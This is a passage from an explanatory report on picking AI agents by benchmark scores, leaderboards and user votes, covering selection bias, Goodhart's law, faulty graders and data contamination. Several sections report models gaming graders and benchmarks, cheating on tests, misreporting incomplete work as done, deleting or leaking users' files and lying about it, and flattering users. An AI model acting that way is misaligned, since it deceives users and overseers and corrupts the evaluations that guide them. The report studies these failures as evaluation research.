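| Standard deviation of true success rates | Share of the lead to believe | Expected true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 points | 0.14 | 61.3% |
| 5 points | 0.51 | 64.6% |
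| 10 points | 0.81 | 67.3% |

An assembler can't observe the true variance, but can estimate it by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, their variance is 49. Subtracting the error variance of 24 leaves an estimated true variance of 25, as in the third row.

If all the agents were tested on the same number of tasks, the correction lowers the winner's score but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some agents were tested on fewer tasks than others. Suppose one agent scores 72% on 25 tasks and another scores 68% on 400, in a pool whose true success rates have a mean of 60% and a variance of 25 squared percentage points. The first agent's error variance is 96, so its expected success rate is 62.5%. The second agent's error variance is 6, so its expected success rate is 66.5%, and it is the better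 choice.

Hu and Tang tried the same kind of correction on their rewritten instructions. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other versions was 5.0 points too high on average. The corrected figure was within 0.6 points of the advantage measured on separate questions. The more accurate estimates did not lead to better final results, though. None of the stricter rules they tested for adopting a new version reliably beat adopting the highest-scoring one.

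The correction can also go wrong. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, warns that the estimate of the true variance is unreliable when there are few candidates, and that the formula can underrate a candidate that really is far better than the others.

### When choosing by score still works

The top-scoring agent can still be a better choice than one picked at random. If true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer among 20 agents will have an average score of about 73% and a true success rate of about 67%. Its score is 6 points too high, but the agent is still nearly 7 points better than a random pick.

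Selection by a proxy works well when the true differences between candidates are large compared with the errors in their scores. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three equally spaced candidates. If neighbours are one standard error apart, the best candidate gets the highest score 73% of the time. This rises to 92% at two standard errors and 98% at three, while the average overestimate falls from 0.54 standard errors to 0.21 and then 0.07. With 100 tasks per agent, a test can therefore usually pick the best of three agents with success rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, but it will often fail if the rates are 58%, 60% and 62%. The decoys in Yuan and colleagues' pool were easy to expose because they were much worse than the working agents.

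Large errors must also be rare for the top score to be a good guide. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed, selecting by the proxy does little harm. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme ability, higher proxy scores can be associated with worse results among the top candidates. Suppose a grading fault gives a small fraction of agents 40 extra points. A small pool may contain no such agents, but in a pool of thousands they could take all the top places.

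### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Luck is only one reason a measure gets worse once people select by it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four forms of this effect in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high proxy score also favors candidates whose score is higher than their true performance, such as the agent that scored 69% with a true rate of 60%.

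In the extremal form, the proxy matches the goal well among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones. For example, agents that finish a task in fewer steps may usually be more competent, but the agent with the fewest steps in a pool of 9,759 may never check its work.

The causal form arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, careful developers may write both better agents and better documentation, so detailed descriptions indicate quality. If a registry's operator then has a language model expand every description, the descriptions become more detailed without the agents getting better, and the assembler loses a useful signal.

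In the adversarial form, other people inflate the score to serve their own goals. A developer who knows that an assembler tries out candidates on short questions can build an agent that answers those but fails at longer work. Developers can also exploit luck by testing many variants in private and publishing only the highest scorer.

More test results help with some of these problems and not with others.

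| Form | What goes wrong | Effect of more results from the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winner was lucky | Four times as many tasks halve the standard error |
| Extremal | The top candidates differ from those for which the proxy worked | Little, unless someone also checks the real work of extreme candidates |
| Causal | Someone changed the proxy without changing the goal | None, because only an experiment can show whether raising the proxy improves the work |
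| Adversarial | Developers adapt to the measure | None, and developers may learn more about the test |

Even in the regressional form, adding tasks removes only the overrating caused by luck. If a test for analysts contains only tidy tables, an agent that is unusually good with tidy tables will stay overrated no matter how many more of them are added. Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart unavoidable for any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to overcome, using Bayesian statistics. The two views are compatible because a correction such as the formula above predicts the average gap between score and ability but can't identify which agents were lucky.

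Keeping a benchmark private makes it harder for developers to adapt to it, but a candidate can still score well by luck. Xu and colleagues point out that the inflation they measured would also occur on private benchmarks.

### The history of over-optimised reward models

Researchers studied these effects in the training of language models before large agent pools existed. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it can score new answers as people would. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. An assembler does much the same when it takes the top-scoring agent from a pool.

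Gao and colleagues wanted to know what happens to real quality as n grows. Human judgments were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, closely following

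R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how strongly the program selects. The constant α describes the benefit of selection, and β describes the damage that builds up as selection becomes stronger. R peaks at d = α/(2β). The value of d grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.4 for the best of 20 to 2.5 for the best of 1,140 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

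Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal form, because normally distributed luck cannot explain it. Under the correction formula, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score, even if the gain is small. In the extremal form, a reward model may learn, for example, that longer answers are better, and keep giving higher scores for length when answers are already too long. Proxies trained on more comparisons did better and were less prone to over-optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

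Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

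*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. In some of the paper's tests, ln M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the quickly diminishing returns. The paper compares reward optimisation to picking the best of many random numbers using noisy comparisons, which is very close to the example of the 20 agents.

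All three studies used a model to judge true quality, so they do not show how far people's preferences would diverge from the proxy. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can. The constants α and β apply to reward models, so they are not a reliable way to predict when a search through agent teams will start to do harm.

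### Choosing agents on a budget

Longer tests reduce the effect of luck on scores, but running agents is expensive. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, November 2026) studied this trade-off using records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent test runs. It compared 34 runs on 48 tasks in a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The highest-scoring run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, a difference of seven tasks. The data could not establish that the more expensive run was really better.

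Even a large gap between two agents can be due to chance when the test has 48 tasks. Only the tasks that exactly one agent solves can show which is better. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss. The probability that five tosses all favour the same agent is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. For six tosses, it is 3.1%. So even if the lower-scoring agent solves no task that the other fails, the agents must differ by six tasks, or 12.5 points. In practice, each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, so the gap has to be wider. Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that the true difference must be about 21 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

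In an analysis of seven benchmarks, each run that was more accurate than every cheaper run was compared with the next such run up in price. The more expensive run always scored higher, but in 27 of 35 comparisons the improvement could have been luck. This doesn't show that the cheaper agents are equally good, because the data are usually also consistent with large differences.

Successive halving made the search much cheaper. It tests every candidate on a small budget, drops the lower-scoring half, spends more on testing the rest and repeats. Testing all 34 runs on every task would cost about $5,400. For about $354, or 6.6% of that, successive halving met the researchers' target of choosing an acceptable run 80% of the time. A run was acceptable if it was affordable and was not demonstrably worse on the full data than the best affordable run. This standard is generous because almost every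 choice is acceptable on a short benchmark. At a quarter of the full cost, successive halving found the exact best run only 60.5% of the time, although its choices were on average just 1.4 points worse than the best.

These figures come from replaying old results and assume the program knows each task's cost in advance. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks, rather than cheapest or tied on all seven.

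A tester can also save money by using fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, March 2026) tried this on eight benchmarks with 33 different harnesses. The simplest method kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail are of little use for ranking them. On the seven benchmarks with enough such tasks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and still gave nearly the same ranking as the full test. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with unfamiliar harnesses. A shortened test may therefore be good enough for choosing an agent but not for predicting its success rate.

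Ndzomga also tried a more elaborate method that searched for the set of tasks that best predicted the scores of earlier agents. It did very well on Terminal-Bench, where it could learn from 101 agents. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with only 22 agents, its rank correlation with the full test fell as low as 0.56, where 1 means an identical ranking. The simple filter's correlation never fell below 0.87 on any of the seven benchmarks. Ndzomga concludes that data-driven selection of tasks "overfits when the agent population shifts". This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to tasks instead of agents, because the search picked tasks that matched the old agents' ranking and part of that match was luck.

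Ndzomga measures success by agreement with the full benchmark, which may itself be unable to tell the agents apart. On the small SWE-bench test, Srinivasan and Menzies found that 40% of all pairs of runs were too close to rank. They also found that the hardest tasks cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty, so a tester who skips the hard tasks may underestimate the cost of using an agent.

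The simple filter needs full results from at least five to ten agents before it can start, and it fails on SciCode, a scientific programming test with only four tasks of medium difficulty. A sudden jump in agents' ability can also make medium tasks easy, in which case Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark again.

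## What benchmark scores get wrong about agents

Besides the effects of luck, a published score can include errors caused by faults in the test. An assembler that copies the score into its registry copies these errors too, and they are often larger than the score differences between competing agents.

### Graders that pass failed work

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) presented the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test targets. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity, and seven failed on outcome validity.

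The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the booking alone. The grader checks only that nothing has changed, so an agent that returns empty answers passes all of these tasks and scores 38%. An agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%, so an assembler choosing between the two by score would select the one that returns empty answers.

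| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline service) | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The checks vary too few properties of the input | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | Signs of an attempted attack count as a successful one | 32.5 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can tamper with the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
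| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The checklist's advice includes keeping agents away from the answers, running a program that can solve every task, and investigating any agent that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of attack in CVE-Bench, then found a shortcut in the test environment. Closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

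In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence showed that an agent could score highly by exploiting such faults alone. Machine Herald (2026) lists the researchers as Hao Wang, Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that their agent scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any of the tasks. Because the team built the agent to exploit graders, its scores show that the graders can be exploited but don't measure how often ordinary agents cheat.

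Ordinary models do cheat, though. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, according to *The Automated Understudy*, an article in the newsletter Notes from the Circus. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. An assembler that picks the highest-scoring agent on a benchmark with weak protections against cheating may therefore be picking the agent that is best at cheating.

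### Tasks the model has already seen

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, has faulty tests and has leaked into training data. OpenAI released it in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed the bad ones. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

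Most of the flawed tests rejected correct repairs. In one task, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one fault, while the tests covered three. These were among the hardest tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If all 82 were impossible to solve from their descriptions, an agent with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

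Some models had information about the tasks that wasn't in the descriptions. The tasks come from public projects whose code and release notes are commonly used to train models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled which later version of the software had introduced that option.

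OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem's wording. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 knew the answers, so OpenAI checked the strongest cases to make sure the questions had not revealed too much. The experiment shows that the models had seen some tasks before, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

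The benchmark also accepts some incorrect repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of its tasks this way, and in which correcting such errors changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard. A developer who uses an agent to repair private code can't tell how much of its benchmark score came from skill, memory or lenient tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because models had memorized much less of it and none could reproduce a complete repair from memory. Notes from the Circus reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months before the withdrawal.

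### The same model in another harness

Changing only the harness can move a score by many points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. It also cites a case from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard where changing the harness moved one model's score by nearly 48 points. The paper notes that gains of 2 to 4 points are often presented as meaningful progress between models.

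A more elaborate harness is not necessarily better. In *Arena*, a paper on a testing tool that shares its name with the voting site, Milev and Kanagala (2026) connected six agent frameworks (software kits for building harnesses) to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same tools. On simple tasks, all six did about equally well. On more complex tasks, the frameworks in which developers program the sequence of steps needed two to four times as much task-specific code, but their results were not correct more often. The Claude Agent SDK used the same general loop for every task, and only the prompt changed.

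That comparison covers one model and three scenarios. *A^2E* (2026) also used a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that success rates and the amount of text the model processed differed greatly between harnesses.

For an assembler, the main question is whether models keep the same ranking when the harness changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in three harness settings on 36 AI research tasks, with three attempts at each. The models kept the same order in every setting, and no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035. The average over three attempts changed more, with Kimi K2.7-Code gaining 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own harness. The average is the better guide for an assembler that runs each agent only once.

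*BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking tasks, compared three open-source harnesses and found that the choice of harness had a modest effect on the quality of the work but a large effect on how long it took. No harness was consistently best for both models tested, so an assembler has to test pairs of model and harness to find the best combination. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tests such pairs by running up to four models in each of four harnesses on the same tasks, four times per task.

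The evidence suggests that agents' rankings often carry over between good general-purpose harnesses, but their success rates, running times and costs carry over less well. This matters when an assembler moves an agent into a team, because it may replace the agent's instructions, limit its tools or cut its time. The published score then describes a different setup from the one the team uses.

### Real work graded by hand

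Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can grade, and a model may be better at those than at the work a customer needs. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. But when Epoch tested the models on work its own staff do, Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

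*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this test's design after its October round. The tasks come from Epoch's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and models must gather context and use tools as the staff do. The score is the share of requirements the output meets. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model, while at 65% a person still has to find and fix the mistakes.

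In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A programming test with known answers would be unlikely to reveal this weakness, but an analyst with the same weakness could ruin the heat-pump study by treating missing sales figures as a collapse in sales.

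The October round of the test had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference is 25/√11, or 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 points is unlikely to be luck. If the standard deviation is 40 points, the standard error is 12 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. The tasks also come from a single research organisation.

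A larger test, reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), produced a different winner. It used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering. Neither real work nor benchmark performance is a single ability, so the choice of tasks can decide the ranking.

Epoch's own index has the same problem. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering. An assembler that used the overall index to choose a programmer would have picked the wrong model.

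Average scores also hide how rarely an agent completes a whole task. AA-Briefcase tests models on office projects with thousands of scattered emails, messages and files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Partial credit may be a fair measure when a person will revise the agent's work, but it is a poor one when the output goes straight to the next agent in a team.

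### Scores from different conditions

Registries often collect scores from several developers, who test their models in different ways. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it announced a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Fable ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh". Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which another model had stepped in.

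The missing tasks probably don't explain the lead. If Fable scored 50% on the 113 tasks, the other nine could raise or lower its average by at most 3.7 points. The cost comparison is weaker, because the maximum setting can add a lot of expense for little benefit. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable leads at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at "xhigh". An assembler with a limited budget needs the score and the cost from the same setting, preferably the one it will use.

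The company that hosts a model can matter even more than the settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which the open model GLM-4.6 took the same science test through 15 hosting services. It scored around 80% on some and below 40% on others. The causes included cut-off answers, usage limits and wrongly transmitted settings. A registry entry that gives only the model's name omits both the host and the settings.

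Models' scores on a combined index can change while the models stay the same. In one week, Artificial Analysis published three versions of its index, replacing some of the tests each time. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 in the first version and by 57 to 55 in the second, and they tied at 53 in the third. At that score, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. An assembler that compared one model's score from the first version with the other's from the third would be comparing results from different sets of tests.

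### Better tests and what they leave unsolved

Keeping the tasks private prevents models from learning the answers in advance. Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over the same series of revisions. Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, wrote a private extension of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and published five models' scores on both tests.

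| Model | Public tasks | Private extension | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 ranked last on the public tasks and first on the private ones. The other models may have learned more from the public tasks, but the results do not prove this. The private tasks may be harder, and they may suit some models better than others. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell why the rankings differ or to spot faulty graders. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, approved one, called three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

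Testers can also replace tasks regularly, which limits the damage from leaks and removes tasks that have become too easy. Epoch dropped a chart-drawing task from its staff test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. But after each replacement, new scores can't be compared with older ones unless someone reruns the older agents. Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent on a group of public benchmarks at roughly $800. At that price, rerunning all 9,759 agents in Wu and colleagues' collection would cost about $7.8 million.

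The third approach is to ask whether the person who ordered the work would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* applies this standard to freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. Human judges are expensive, but an AI judge can miss problems that a client would care about. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked an image of a 3D model. According to The Decoder, a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

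FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether the maintainer responsible for a project's code would accept an agent's change. For the first version, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The grading covers correctness, style, the quality of the agent's own tests and whether the agent changed only what it should. TechStackups reports that FrontierCode wrongly accepts 81% fewer solutions than SWE-bench Pro. Version 2.0 followed in October 2026.

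Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark uses hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers in place of a maintainer's review of every change. An agent could therefore satisfy the criteria with a change that the maintainer would refuse. Epoch did not have enough information to say whether version 1.1 was sound.

Carefully designed tasks also take so long to write that the test stays small. The first version had 150 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, or about 7 points on the hardest 50 tasks alone. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. On a test of similar size, a half-point gap would be far too small to show which model writes better code, but the difference in cost would be a good reason to choose Sol.

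## What users' votes and ratings measure and what they miss

Votes avoid several problems with benchmarks. Arena's users write their own prompts, so a model can't memorise the answers in advance. They can ask for things that have no answer key, such as a wedding speech or a market study, and their requests show what they want, which a benchmark's designer has to guess. LMArena (2026), as Arena was then called, argued in January that measuring AI's real utility requires having real users try it, and reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that anyone can audit the leaderboard, because the company publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its data. Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, so it has a commercial interest in votes being the standard.

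Even an honest vote records only which of two answers one person liked better after reading both, and that answer may be the less correct one. The user may not see how an agent did the work, and an average over many users can hide large disagreements among them.

### Appealing answers and correct ones

Length and formatting influence votes. In 2024, LMArena corrected its ranking for the length of answers and for markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type, and the order of the models changed. This correction, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

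log-odds that A beats B = θA − θB + β × (style of A − style of B)

Here β measures how strongly a style feature sways voters. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that. Removing the length effect leaves 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%. This correction can go too far, because some answers are long for a good reason. If better models also tend to write more, votes alone can't fully separate the effect of quality from the effect of length.

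User ratings can also reward flattery, which is harder to count than words or headings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In May, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release liked it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. An assembler that learns from such ratings could likewise send more and more work to an agent that agrees with every user.

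Competition for approval can also make models less truthful. IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip* describes a Stanford experiment in which pairs of language models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini simulated the audience and picked the winners, and the researchers trained the models on the winning texts. Sales performance rose by 6.3% and deceptive claims by 14%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, although the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. A simulated audience may be easier or harder to mislead than people, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be with human voters. Some developers tune models for voters, as Meta did with an experimental version of Llama 4 (Willison, 2025).

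### Adding facts to the vote

In July 2026, Arena introduced a version of its text and search rankings that also counts factual accuracy. Arena takes a random sample of past comparisons and extracts the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. If g is A's average minus B's, then

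A's factuality result = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / τ))

The constant τ controls how large a gap must be to count as a clear win. If A's claims average 0.95, B's average 0.80 and τ is 0.1, A gets 0.82 of a win and B gets 0.18.

When only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties if those claims are true overall and loses if they are false. A model can therefore avoid losing on factuality by making no checkable claims, but users are unlikely to vote for its answers.

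Arena fits one set of scores to both the votes and the factuality results, weighting the votes at 75% and the factuality results at 25%. With only two models, the fitted win rate is the weighted average. If A wins 60% of the votes but only 30% of the factuality comparisons, the combined rate is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 52.5%. A's lead in score shrinks from 70 points to 17, and it would vanish if factuality had a weight of one third. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that if factuality had a weight of 100%, a short answer that is entirely true would beat a much more useful one that is 90% true.

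As the weight on factuality increased, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, and most open models also lost points. Google's most factual models were still the old Gemini 2.5 series, even though voters preferred newer models from nearly every developer.

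Across all models, preference and factuality were only weakly positively correlated. Because the search agents checked more than 2 million claims, this is strong evidence that votes miss much of what makes an answer accurate. But the result depends on the agents' verdicts, which Arena itself calls pedantic. The adjustment was also off by default at launch, so an assembler that copied the default ranking got none of its benefit.

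The adjustment covers only claims that someone can look up on the web, so it doesn't cover an agent's claim that it ran all the tests and they passed.

### Work the user cannot see

Users of agents mostly judge the finished product. Arena (2026) reports that sessions in its Agent Mode averaged about 16.5 tool calls in one week of 2026, and few people would want to inspect each one. The first version of Arena's agent ranking, in June, combined five signals. Three depended on the user's reaction: clicks on approval buttons, praise or complaints in messages, and whether the user accepted the agent's corrections. The other two came from the software environment and measured how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands and whether it called tools that did not exist. Arena updated the signals in November.

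When a request had several parts, agents usually attempted all of them, and the typical fault was leaving one unfinished. More rarely, an agent presented the result as complete when it could have pointed out the unfinished part. Arena calls this "bluffing" and considers it the more consequential fault, but does not report how often it happened.

Bluffing can raise an agent's ratings. Suppose the analyst in the heat-pump study finds sales figures for only four of the five years. The manufacturer may click the approval button if the analyst invents the fifth year's figures, because the table looks complete, but may complain if the analyst reports that they are missing. An agent that invents data can therefore get better ratings than one that reports the gap, at least until someone checks the figures.

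Users can miss damage to their files in the same way. yolofs' *Study breakdown* classifies incidents in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked users' files. The agents overlooked the damage in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and lied in 11%, for example by inventing successful test results. In 42% of cases, the damage reached outside the project the agent was working on, where the user had less reason to look. These percentages cover only incidents that someone discovered, so they don't measure how often agents damage files.

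An agent's report of its own work can be wrong, so it doesn't replace checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reported no problems right after erasing a file. An agent's report may also miss changes, because a harmless-looking command can start other programs that change files. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. In several cases, the agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

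Arena now measures some of this behaviour separately in its Alignment Index, released on 8 October. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists the index's three signals as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena reports that newer models do better, but that leading models still delete files without permission or claim to have done checks they never did. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers.

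That same week, no OpenAI model was in the top ten of Arena's overall vote ranking, so the ranking would have given an assembler little help in finding a trustworthy agent. This doesn't prove that voters overlook misconduct, because the vote ranking and the Alignment Index cover different kinds of work.

Grok does worse on two other tests of honesty than it does on the index. The security company Gray Swan tested whether models chase a higher score instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 78% for Grok and 11% for Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. These results may differ from the index because the tests offer shortcuts that ordinary users' tasks rarely contain. Opus 5.5 does well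 on all three measures, so the evidence for its honesty is stronger than for Grok's.

Neither real sessions nor staged tests are enough alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how a test would judge them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Still, models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in production. Such tests may therefore be more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will misbehave.

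### Users who need different things

Suppose two agents can write the heat-pump study. Agent A writes a slightly more readable report, while agent B also delivers its tables as spreadsheets. Of the users who order such studies, 60% only read the report and slightly prefer A. The other 40% have to load the figures into planning software, so A's tables are little use to them. The table shows how much each group benefits, on a scale from 0 to 10.

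| Users | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% who read the report | 7 | 6 |
| 40% who need spreadsheets | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 5.0 | 7.2 |

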